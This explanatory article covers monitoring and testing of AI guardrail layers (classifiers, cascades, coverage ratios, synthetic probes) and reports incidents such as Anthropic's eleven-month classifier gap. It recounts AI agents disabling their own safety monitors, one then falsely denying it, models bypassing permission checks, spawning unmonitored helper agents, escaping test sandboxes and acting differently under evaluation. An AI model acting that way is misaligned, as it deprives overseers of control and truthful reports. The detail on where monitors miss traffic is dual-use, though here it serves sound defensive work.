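# Health Monitoring and Continuous-Integration Testing of AI Guardrail Layers

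## Guardrail layers and what it means for one to be down

A guardrail layer is a safeguard that can, by itself, stop a harmful request to an AI model or a harmful answer from it. Companies that offer large language models usually protect each one with several layers. These can include the model's own training to refuse dangerous requests, a classifier (a separate model that reads a request or an answer and returns a verdict such as allow or block), and a filter made of fixed rules. Health monitoring means checking, while the service runs, that every layer still acts on the requests it should. Continuous integration (CI) means running automatic tests on each change to code, configuration or model before release, and these tests can include checks of the layers. Operators need both because a layer can stop working while the service continues to answer requests.

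Users will rarely report a failed guardrail. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes guardrails as adding delay and cost to every request without adding a feature that users asked for. So when a classifier fails, answers may arrive a little sooner and a few more requests may succeed. If no alarm goes off either, the operator has a silent outage, a period in which a layer does not act on some or all of the traffic and nobody knows. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a silent outage that lasted eleven months.

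### One request from end to end

A route is a path by which requests reach the model. A chat app is one route, and the programming interface (API) for outside developers is another. An internal tool or a platform for contractors would also be a route. Each route needs its own connection to the guardrail layers and can lose it while the other routes stay connected.

The question first goes to an input classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, a language model fine-tuned for this one job. The software wraps the whole request in a template that describes the task, and the classifier's next token (a word or a piece of one) serves as the verdict. If the verdict is block, the main model never receives the question. Otherwise the main model receives it and may refuse to answer because of its refusal training. Anthropic counts that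 training among the baseline protections that all its models had before it added classifiers.

If the model starts to answer, an output classifier has to check the text as it is generated, because chat services show it to the user immediately. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier to estimate, after every token, the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. With y = 1 for a harmful answer and t₁…tₖ for the answer's first k tokens, the classifier computes p(y = 1 | t₁…tₖ) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The service cuts the answer off as soon as that value passes a set threshold, but the user has already seen the text shown before then.

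Slower classifiers later review logged exchanges (each a request and its answer). Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that they can outperform the real-time classifiers because they don't face the same limits on delay and computing power. However, they cannot intervene right away, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out. Offline review therefore does not count as a guardrail layer here, though it can reveal that a layer has let something through.

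The classifiers provide much of the protection. Sharma and colleagues ran an automated test with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards. The system refused over 95% of them with classifiers and 14% without. Models refuse ordinary harmful requests more easily than jailbreaks, so the 14% is not a general measure of refusal training. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

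Anthropic began using classifiers of this type in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, covering only biological weapons at first. From the start, it exempted some vetted organisations from certain classifier actions. A missing block is therefore not always a fault, and the operator has to track which ones are deliberate.

The design has since changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, describes two stages for cybersecurity. The first is an activation probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers the model computes internally while handling a request. It screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity. The probe's output and that of a separate language model then together determine whether to block the request. On most interfaces, blocked requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead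 of being refused. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, with the Fable 5.2 release in November, blocked biology requests went to Claude Opus 5.

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Mythos goes to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards make it possible to offer Fable to everyone. If Fable's classifiers were down on a route, any member of the public using that route would be using something close to Mythos.

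### Parallel, sequential and cascaded layers

The effect of an outage depends first on how the software treats a missing verdict. A layer fails open if the service lets the request through when no verdict comes, and fails closed if the service refuses it. People usually notice quickly when a layer that fails closed is down, because they stop getting answers. Operators have to weigh that disruption against the risk of letting harm through. The comparison below assumes layers that fail open, because their outages can go unnoticed.

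In a parallel arrangement, every layer checks every request, and any layer can block it. If one layer goes down, the others still check the same traffic as before, so the service misses only the harmful requests that the failed layer alone would have caught. The drawback is that the operator must run every layer on every request.

In a sequential arrangement, each layer receives what the previous one let through. The chemistry question went through the input classifier, the model and the output classifier in that order. When the input classifier goes down, the output classifier still checks every answer, and its workload barely grows, because classifiers of this kind block well under 1% of normal traffic. But it now also receives answers to requests that the input classifier would have blocked. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to catch, among other things, requests whose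 answers would be unintelligible to anyone who had not seen the request. An output classifier that reads only answers is weak against these requests, so it can perform worse when the input classifier is down, even if it is working normally itself.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses that weakness by replacing the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Paid testers found serious holes in it about half as often per query, although the counts were small (2 in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the pair). This looks like an improvement against attackers, but it makes outages worse, because one crash now removes both the check on the request and the check on the answer.

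The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computation than the old pair, so the same team built a cascade, in which a lightweight screening stage checks all traffic and determines whether a stronger classifier runs. Their first cascade used a screening model about a third the size of the strong one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. For the production version, they replaced the screening model with an activation probe, which adds almost no computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. In a month-long trial on real traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system needed about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a two-tier system, where a fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology.

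The paper is about attackers, but the way its two classifiers are connected also determines the effect of an outage. If the probe stops returning scores and the software treats a missing score as a low one, the share of traffic that reaches the strong classifier falls from 5.5% to zero. Neither classifier then screens any traffic, even though the strong one still works and would correctly answer a test request sent to it directly.

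Treating a missing score as a high one avoids this, but it sends all traffic to the strong classifier, about eighteen times its usual load. The classifier will start to time out unless the operator has kept that much capacity in reserve.

A dead strong classifier does damage too, in a way that depends on a detail of the code. For escalated exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues combine the two scores as

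z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

where a higher z means more likely harmful. Take made-up numbers: the service blocks above 1, the probe gives 1.5 and the strong classifier gives 2. The sum is 1.725, a block. If the strong classifier is down and the software fills in 0 for its score, the sum is 0.825 and the answer goes out, even though the probe's own score of 1.5 was above the line. Software that fell back on the probe's score alone would have blocked it.

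So two classifiers are not always two layers. The strong classifier in a cascade acts only on what the probe passes to it, so it cannot stop a harmful request by itself, and the cascade counts as one layer. Suppose each of two classifiers is down 0.1% of the time, independently of the other. In parallel, both are down together for a millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. In a cascade that treats missing scores as low, both are out of action whenever the probe is down, which is almost nine hours a year. The half-minute estimate is optimistic because classifiers often share servers, configuration files and release dates. A single fault that takes down or blinds several layers at once is called a common-cause failure, and it can make a parallel arrangement perform as badly as a cascade.

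### Ways for a layer to be down

A layer is down on a route when the verdict its tested version would have given does not determine what the user receives. A crash is the most obvious cause, but there are others.

- The classifier's process crashes, or the machine it runs on disappears, and no verdict comes back.
- The classifier runs but answers too late. The service waits for a fixed time and then goes on without it. Timeouts tend to come with heavy load or very long requests, so the outage may affect only part of the traffic.
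- Traffic goes around the classifier. An engineer opens a new route and forgets to connect it, or an exemption meant for one vetted customer covers more accounts than it should. Every verdict that the classifier does return is still valid.
- The wrong version or threshold is live. An activation probe fits one particular model: the probe in the production cascade used the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guarded. Put a new model behind an old probe and the scores may mean nothing. A mistyped threshold is just as easy to miss, because the number of blocks changes for good reasons too. In early testing Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, as Help Net Security reported, and the company maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before.
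- The classifier computes the right verdict and the service ignores it. New classifiers often run for a while in shadow mode, where the operator records their verdicts without acting on them. A classifier that someone forgets to take out of shadow mode protects nobody.

Sharma and colleagues found a partial case of an ignored verdict after inviting 405 people to look for jailbreaks. One participant's report at first seemed to show a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a field. They investigated and found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, roughly a hundred words, after the flag.

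That report described what looked like evasion but was an outage. In evasion, an attacker finds a request that the layer misclassifies. The layer runs and the service acts on its output, but the output is wrong. The remedy is to retrain the classifier, whereas an outage requires repairing the software or configuration around it. An outage also takes much less effort to exploit. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on earlier versions of its classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four got through all eight, and each needed an estimated 33 hours or more. While the classifiers are down, an attacker can skip that work and faces only the model's refusal training and any other remaining layers. All the published figures on how well classifiers resist attack assume that the classifiers are running.

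Some cases fall in between. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a task and, very rarely, starting helper agents with permission checks switched off. Anthropic says all of this occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. No outside attacker was involved, but some actions went ahead without the check that should have covered them.

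To catch an outage on live traffic, an operator needs a page, which is an urgent alert that the on-call engineer must acknowledge. To catch a fault before release, the operator needs a probe set, a fixed collection of harmful and harmless test requests, each with the verdict that the layers should give. A CI test can run the whole set against every new version. A probe set is unrelated to an activation probe, which is a classifier.

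## An eleven-month outage that no alarm caught

Anthropic hires people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate their answers on what it calls human-feedback platforms, which are a separate route to the models. Anthropic launched its biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025, but they did not run on any traffic from these platforms until April 2026, and no alarm went off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the second in a series that assesses the catastrophic risks from all the company's models, made the gap public on 14 August 2026.

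Roughly 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That is about 400,000 a day. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than just rate a fixed set of answers, so the route worked much like a chat app without biological classifiers.

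Anthropic left the vetting to the vendors. Many of them could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for, who are individuals or small groups with limited resources. In a footnote, the company concedes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. A job in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, would have been enough.

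### One flag for blocking and logging

The cause was a flag, a marker on a request that determines how the software handles it. This flag exempted requests from the classifiers, and Anthropic had meant it for internal use only. Such an exemption can be sensible, for example when researchers want to measure how often a model refuses by itself. But traffic from the feedback platforms also carried the flag, so the exemption covered 50,000 people outside the company.

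The flag turned off the blocking. It also turned off the log of what the classifiers caught, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. So harmful requests could go through without any record reaching the people who review suspicious traffic.

Either fault alone would have done less damage. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, reviewers would have seen many logged harmful requests that the service had answered, because red-teamers were sending harmful biology requests on these platforms as part of their job. If it had turned off only the logging, the classifiers would still have protected the route. With both off, the platforms' records looked the same as those of a route where nobody asks about weapons.

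The gap was also harder to notice because the classifiers had never run on this route, so there was no drop in blocks. A coverage ratio, the share of a route's requests for which a layer returns a valid verdict, would have been zero from the first day, but someone has to calculate it for that route to see the gap.

The Next Web does not report how Anthropic found the gap. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* says only that the company found it after publishing its previous risk report in February.

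### What Anthropic found in the transcripts

Without classifier logs, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, to look for harmful biological content in what people had typed during the eleven months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts.

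| Who produced the transcript | Marked as high risk | Number that staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | 0 |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30 |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, but they identified a handful of conversations that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

This is good evidence about the 62 but much weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, because staff read only 30 of those 378. If 34 of the 378 had come from someone with bad intentions, a random sample of 30 would still have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. Staff might also have read a malicious transcript and taken it for an ordinary exercise. By Anthropic's account, a red-teaming job was a likely way in for an attacker, whose requests would have looked like everyone else's work.

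Sonnet 5 may also have missed harmful transcripts. The Next Web reports that it screened the human turns, which could miss a harmful answer to a harmless-looking question. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads questions and answers together for much the same reason. Clubic reports that the review covered whole exchanges, which would remove this problem. Neither outlet gives a miss rate for Sonnet 5 in this role, so there is no way to estimate how many it missed.

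Anthropic could do the review only because it still had the text. On a customer route, some or all of the text might have been gone by the time staff found the gap. ai.rud.is reports that the company is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which would let staff check only the last month of an eleven-month gap. They would have no transcripts to check for customers whose data Anthropic does not keep.

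### Reasons to think the harm was small

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. It cites the result of the review and the fact that most of the conversations were short. As ai.rud.is summarises the reasoning, serious help with a biological weapon takes weeks of repeated interaction.

Short conversations don't rule out sustained use, though. 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people is an average of 2,660 each. The real numbers will have varied a lot, but with an average that high, somebody could easily have spread one project over dozens of short conversations. A search that scores one transcript at a time would have trouble finding it. Anthropic makes the same argument for keeping customer data longer, because the steps of a weapons project may each look harmless, and the pattern appears only when someone looks at them together.

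The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes the premise. He agrees that sustained use is riskier than a single exchange, but argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or a few specific problems, and that one answer could solve one of them. If so, the length of the conversations offers little reassurance.

There are better reasons to think that nothing terrible happened. Very few people want to build such weapons, as thezvi also notes, and those who do face many other barriers. As far as the published accounts show, the flag also did not affect the model's refusal training, so the model could still refuse plain requests. Together these reasons make serious harm unlikely. However, they would be just as true if Anthropic had never built the classifiers, which exist for the rare person who tries to build such a weapon and is prepared to work around a refusal.

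### A worse rating for February

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) came out while the gap was open. It rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons (known types rather than new designs) as "very low but not negligible". The safeguards behind that rating included real-time classifiers, which Anthropic had tested through red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), and manual vetting of users exempted from the classifiers. At the time, the flag was exempting a workforce of about 50,000 that Anthropic had not vetted.

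The February assessment had not considered the feedback platforms. Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed that month as low, one step above very low. Red-teaming and bug bounties had given it evidence on how well the classifiers resisted attack where they ran, but it had no comparable evidence on whether they ran everywhere they should.

The company also concludes more broadly that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is exactly the right worry. If someone claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had reached the model by a path without classifiers rather than found a jailbreak.

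Other failures in the August report support the warning. Misconfigured filters let transcripts from research on deceptive model behaviour into the training data of several model generations before anyone noticed. In another case, which ai.rud.is recounts, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents that skipped permission checks, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. Anthropic discovered the helper agents because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

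### Contractors with an API key

Anthropic learned of a second failure on the feedback platforms from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, which let them send requests to the company's models. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was among the company's most capable models and not open to the public.

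The access path stayed open for several weeks, and for roughly two of them it allowed access to Mythos Preview with no blocking biological classifiers in place. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. According to The Next Web, nobody took model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk from the incident low.

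The response took only ninety minutes, less than half a percent of two weeks. Nearly all the exposure came before the tip, so a faster response would have made almost no difference. Discovery was slow and depended on someone outside the company deciding to get in touch.

ai.rud.is notes that the contractors' access ran through the vendors' environment, not Anthropic's production API. The missing classifiers were therefore probably part of the larger gap. A leaked key was a greater risk on this route because the person holding it faced one fewer guardrail layer.

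### Controls against accidental exemptions

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic described new precautions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It was still building controls on the models it runs internally, to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than intended. It had already extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

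The post responds to different incidents, which Anthropic had disclosed in July. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured third-party test environment had left internet access open. Anthropic investigated only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, when it needed several.

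Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors its internal cyber evaluations in real time. If a model aggressively probes the test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. It also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.

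The planned internal controls should help when an employee starts an agent under an outdated setting. As described, they would not have caught the human-feedback gap, because it involved contractors using vendor platforms, not employees running agents. If Anthropic had applied a rule similar to the one for outside evaluators, requiring someone to verify the classifiers before the feedback platforms went live with a new model, a harmful test request sent through a platform would probably have revealed the problem.

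### Agents that turned off monitoring

Anthropic says it publishes failures like these partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web reported that, as of August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. In October, OpenAI disclosed a related problem in which its own AI agents had turned the safeguards off.

The Korea Times article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that two agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring during routine internal coding work. The monitoring is meant to detect models acting against people's wishes. On 3 October, one agent switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. Three days later, another removed its own monitor and then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI also saw several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

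This kind of monitoring only raises alerts, so it is not a guardrail layer, but losing it can still let an ordinary failure go unnoticed. The second agent's denial also shows that operators cannot rely on asking an agent whether its monitor is running. They need evidence from a system the agent cannot change.

*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not yet have a satisfying explanation for the behaviour. The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously, or the models may have a tendency to avoid monitoring. The remedy depends on the cause, because an agent that has misread an instruction will probably stop when the software blocks the change, while one that tends to avoid monitoring may look for another way to do so.

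TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* describes two changes. OpenAI's automatic review of agents' actions will now detect and block attempts to disable the monitoring. Agent workloads will also need a valid safety case, which is a documented argument that the work is safe to run. OpenAI's systems will automatically terminate any workload without one.

OpenAI's safety-case rule makes the system fail closed, meaning that work stops when proof is missing. Anthropic's feedback platforms kept running for eleven months because nothing in the software required proof that the classifiers were on. OpenAI's rule will catch an outage only if the safety case includes a current check of the monitor, because a document approved last month cannot show whether the monitor is running today.

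## What a health monitor measures

A health monitor collects numbers from the running service and raises an alarm when they leave their normal range. Six signals are useful for guardrail layers, but none reveals every kind of outage, so operators have to combine several.

| Signal | Crash | Late verdicts | Traffic that skips the layer | Wrong version or threshold | Ignored verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
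| Liveness and latency | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Coverage ratio | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Block rate and scores | On busy routes | If widespread | Only if blocks drop | If the change is large | If the gateway also counts blocks |
| Synthetic probes | Yes | Sometimes | On probed routes | If the change is large | Yes |
| Fingerprint | No | No | No | Yes | If it includes shadow mode |
| Missing-data alarm | Yes | No | On listed routes | No | No |

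### Liveness and latency

The simplest signals are whether the classifier's process is running and how long it takes to answer. A monitoring program sends each copy of the classifier a short message every few seconds and raises an alarm if no reply comes. It also records how long real verdicts take, because rising delays are an early sign of timeouts.

The operator should count how many verdicts miss the time limit, because the average delay doesn't show this. Suppose the service waits 300 milliseconds for a verdict and then fails open. A classifier could average 80 milliseconds and still take more than 300 for one request in a hundred, and those requests would go through unchecked.

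A process can also answer these messages while no traffic reaches it. Watching the service from outside doesn't help much either. Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, describes a chat request that returns status 200 (the web's code for success) in 4.2 seconds, even though one of its five model calls picked the wrong tool and the user got a useless answer. A request that skipped its classifier would also return 200, probably in less time.

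### Coverage ratio

A coverage ratio divides a layer's valid verdicts by the route's requests. The gateway, the server where requests enter, should count the requests, and the layer should count its verdicts. If the layer supplied both numbers, any request that never reached it would be missing from both, and coverage would look like 100% even if half the traffic bypassed the layer. In Anthropic's eleven-month gap, for example, the layer had no record of the traffic it missed.

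Operators need a separate coverage ratio for each route. If an app handles 990,000 requests a day and a contractor platform handles 10,000, a guardrail layer that checks every app request but skips the platform has 99% coverage overall and zero on the platform.

A health monitor should count only real verdicts and treat timeouts, errors and default values filled in by the software as missing. In a cascade, the operator should check that the activation probe scores every request and that the strong classifier returns a verdict on everything the probe escalates. The second check alone would miss a probe that has failed and escalates nothing.

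Coverage calculated from traces, which are detailed records of each step in handling a request, can be unreliable because many services keep only some of their traces. Sentry's *Sample AI traces at 100% without sampling everything* describes a developer who kept 10% of traces in production and then found that the steps he needed for debugging were missing. Sentry's software decides at the start of a request whether to keep the trace, and that decision applies to every model call in the request.

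Suppose a faulty exemption covers one customer who sends five requests a day. If the system records only 10% of traces, there is a 59% chance that a day's records contain none of the five. If the gateway counts every request but the verdict count comes from those sampled traces, a healthy layer appears to have 10% coverage. Simple counters use few enough resources to run on every request, which avoids both problems.

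Large gaps do occur in practice. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports their finding that about 10% of the traffic OpenAI should have monitored on Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July. These monitors raise alerts rather than block, but the same calculation applies. With nine tenths of the traffic still under review, flags would have kept arriving and the monitor would have looked healthy.

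The gateway also has to count every call to a model. Earlier in the year, David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to Diario TI, he found a bug that left calls to helper agents unreviewed, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. A gateway that counted one request per user task would have missed the bug, because the main agent's own calls still went to the monitor.

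Full coverage is no proof that a layer works. A classifier that answers "allow" to everything has a coverage ratio of 100%.

### Sampling rates at Anthropic

Some monitors, such as Anthropic's offline monitors on its internal traffic, read only part of the traffic by design, so the operator has to compare their coverage with a target below 100%. ai.rud.is lists the following rates from the August risk report, whose data run to 15 July.

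| Internal traffic | Monitor | What the monitor reads | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking answers from common agent software | Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer only | All |
| Extended-thinking answers with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | Answer only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and answer | 25% |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and answer | 0.2% |
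| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and answer | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Extended thinking means the model reasons at length before it answers. About half of the text from common agent software reaches the Opus 4.8 monitor at some point. A second stage then filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for staff to read.

The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened on traffic sampled at the 0.2% rate. Diario TI reports the same. If the monitor picks exchanges independently, it has about a 2% chance of reading at least one exchange from a ten-exchange incident. An incident would need to run for about 350 exchanges for that chance to reach 50%.

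A low target also makes it harder to notice when the monitor stops. At 0.02%, a working monitor reads one exchange in 5,000 on average, but 37% of the time it would read none of the next 5,000, so a gap of that length is only weak evidence that it has stopped.

These rates are probably out of date for agents, because Anthropic had extended its offline monitoring by the end of August. Anthropic gave no new percentages when it described the change.

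### Block rate and scores

Coverage counts verdicts whether or not they are correct. To find a classifier that answers every request but gives wrong answers, operators can track its block rate (the share of requests it blocks) and the distribution of its scores. For instance, a mistyped threshold can cause a sudden drop in blocks on the day of a release.

Scores contain more information than blocks because every request gets a score, while blocks are rare. If the software starts recording missing scores as 0, a spike appears at exactly 0 in the score distribution. If someone replaces the model but keeps the old activation probe, the whole distribution may shift, even if few requests cross the threshold.

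The gateway should also count the blocks it enforces. If the layer records 60 blocks an hour and the gateway enforces none of them, the service is not applying the layer's verdicts, possibly because someone left the classifier in shadow mode.

Block rates also change for harmless reasons. For example, one persistent tester may have produced half of last week's blocks and then stopped testing. A second monitor on the same traffic can help to identify such cases. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After each answer, the software gives Claude a short instruction to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. On Claude Fable 5, this monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of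 1%.

Zhang and colleagues use self-assessment to find misuse, but an operator could also use it to check a classifier. If the classifier flags less but self-assessment does not, the classifier may have broken, since a drop in harmful requests should reduce flags from both.

It would be better to measure what share of self-assessment's high-priority conversations the classifier also flagged than to count all flags. In a complete classifier outage, that share falls to zero, whatever users are asking about. Its baseline has to be reset whenever the main model changes, because the same model does the self-assessment. The total number of flags would barely move even if real misuse changed a lot, because most flags are false positives. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag about 780 of them along with roughly 10,000 harmless ones.

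NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) describes a different cross-check in OpenAI's internal monitoring. Activation probes screen activity first, and a reviewing model examines what they flag. OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes cleared. If the probes broke and cleared everything, that sample would still contain about 5% of the concerning cases, and a jump in the number of such cases in the sample would point to the broken probes. Without the sample, the reviewing model would receive nothing, and there would be no sign of the cases it was missing.

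### How long a silence has to last

The most obvious warning sign in a block rate is a drop to zero. The fewer blocks a route normally has, the longer the operator has to wait before that drop means anything.

Assume that blocks arrive at a steady average of L per hour and independently of each other. The probability of no block in t hours is then

P(no block) = exp(−L·t)

A healthy layer has only a one-in-a-million chance of staying silent for time t when L·t is about 13.8. That takes about 14 minutes on a route with 60 blocks an hour and 14 days on a route with one block a day.

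On a busy route with 60 blocks an hour, any single gap between blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of lasting at least 14 minutes. Because the route has so many gaps, a silence that long will happen by chance about once every two years, which is still rare enough for an alarm.

Real traffic is less even. If the rate falls from 60 blocks an hour to 6 at night, a healthy layer has a 25% chance of going 14 minutes without a block, and the alarm would go off night after night. To prevent this, the alarm would have to wait 2.3 hours. Blocks also come in clusters, because someone who gets blocked often tries again. This makes long gaps more common than the formula predicts, so operators should check the formula against their own records before relying on it.

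Live traffic contains too few harmful requests for any statistical method to make passive monitoring much faster, so the operator has to create harmful requests to test the guardrail.

### Synthetic probes

A synthetic probe is a test request with a known correct verdict, which the operator sends through the live system on a schedule. Suppose the operator sends one every minute and a healthy layer misses 2% of them. An alert after every failure would give about 29 false alarms a day. If the alert waits for three failures in a row, the probability for any three probes is

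0.02³ = 0.000008

or one in 125,000. At one probe a minute, that is a false alarm about once in three months. In a complete outage every probe fails, so the alert comes after about three minutes, even on a route where nobody has asked for anything harmful in weeks.

The three-month figure assumes that misses are independent, but they may not be. A classifier that misses a text once will often miss the same text again, so the operator should vary the probes. Heavy load can also make several probes in a row time out. If the overall miss rate stays at 2% but half of all failures are immediately followed by another, false alarms rise to three or four a day.

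Probes are also slow to reveal partial outages. If one of ten servers has lost its classifier and requests go to the servers at random, a probe fails about 12% of the time, and three failures in a row take more than 11 hours to occur on average. The coverage ratio would fall to 90% almost immediately.

A probe has to take the same path as a user's request. A probe sent straight to the classifier tests only the classifier and skips the rest of the path, such as the first stage of a cascade. The operator should send probes from an ordinary account through the gateway, on every route, and check the responses.

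One layer may hide another's outage. If the input classifier is down, the model may still refuse the harmful request sent as a probe, so the monitor needs a record of which layer blocked it. Another option is to set each classifier to block a particular nonsense phrase that the other layers would let through. This would test whether the classifier is connected, but not whether it still recognises harmful requests.

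Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran its new monitors on recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into that company's systems. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is good evidence that the monitors can recognise such an attack, but a replay doesn't show that they are receiving current traffic.

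The system must not be able to recognise a probe as a test, because ordinary software often treats test traffic differently, even with no intent to deceive. A test account may be on an exemption list or use a newer server. If the service caches earlier results, it may return yesterday's block for a repeated text even though the classifier has since failed. Wording each probe differently prevents this.

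Refusal training gives another reason to make probes look like normal traffic, since a model might refuse an obvious test but answer a similar request from a user. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour. This evidence is about large models, not the small classifiers around them, but realistic probes are a sensible precaution for both.

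The operator still has to tell probes from real requests afterwards. Otherwise the probes will inflate the misuse statistics, and abuse staff may ban the accounts that send them. A label on the request would solve this but make the probe recognisable. Keeping a list of probe identifiers in a separate system and using it to remove the probes from the records is safer.

Even a well-hidden probe tests only the account it runs on and the subject it covers. It won't detect an exemption given to a different customer, and a biology probe won't detect that the classifier has stopped recognising chemical weapons.

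### A fingerprint of the version in use

A fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from a classifier's version, threshold and other settings, so it changes if any of them changes. Each server sends its fingerprint with every verdict, and the monitor compares it with the fingerprint of the release that passed testing. A mismatch reveals a wrong version or threshold before any harmful request arrives.

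The fingerprint must describe what the server ran, not what someone asked it to run, because the two can differ. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) asked several language models to judge 1,119 proposed actions by AI agents. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, gave the verdicts in 50 of the 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5.

The switch followed a refusal in 12 of those batches, and the transcript showed a change of version in two others. Yang could identify the remaining 36 only from a logged field that recorded which model served each call. An older set of verdicts in the same study lacks this field, so any switches in it can't be detected.

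The switches were also uneven. Of the actions a judge should have blocked, Opus 4.8 judged 79% in one collection of test cases and 32% in another. Yang does not claim to know why. Checking a few calls is therefore not enough for a health monitor, because they may all come from traffic that still gets the right model.

An alias, a general name that a provider can point to different models over time, is especially easy to misread. Yang requested "deepseek-chat" 1,638 times and got a model called "deepseek-v4-flash" every time. A configuration file that contains only the alias would look the same after the provider replaced the model behind it.

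A different version of a model, even a newer one, can be much worse at blocking harmful actions. Claude Sonnet 5 let through 95 of 560 harmful actions in Yang's main comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 let through 21 in a later run and 38 in an earlier one. The runs differed in other ways too, but Yang attributes most of Sonnet 5's higher count to the version.

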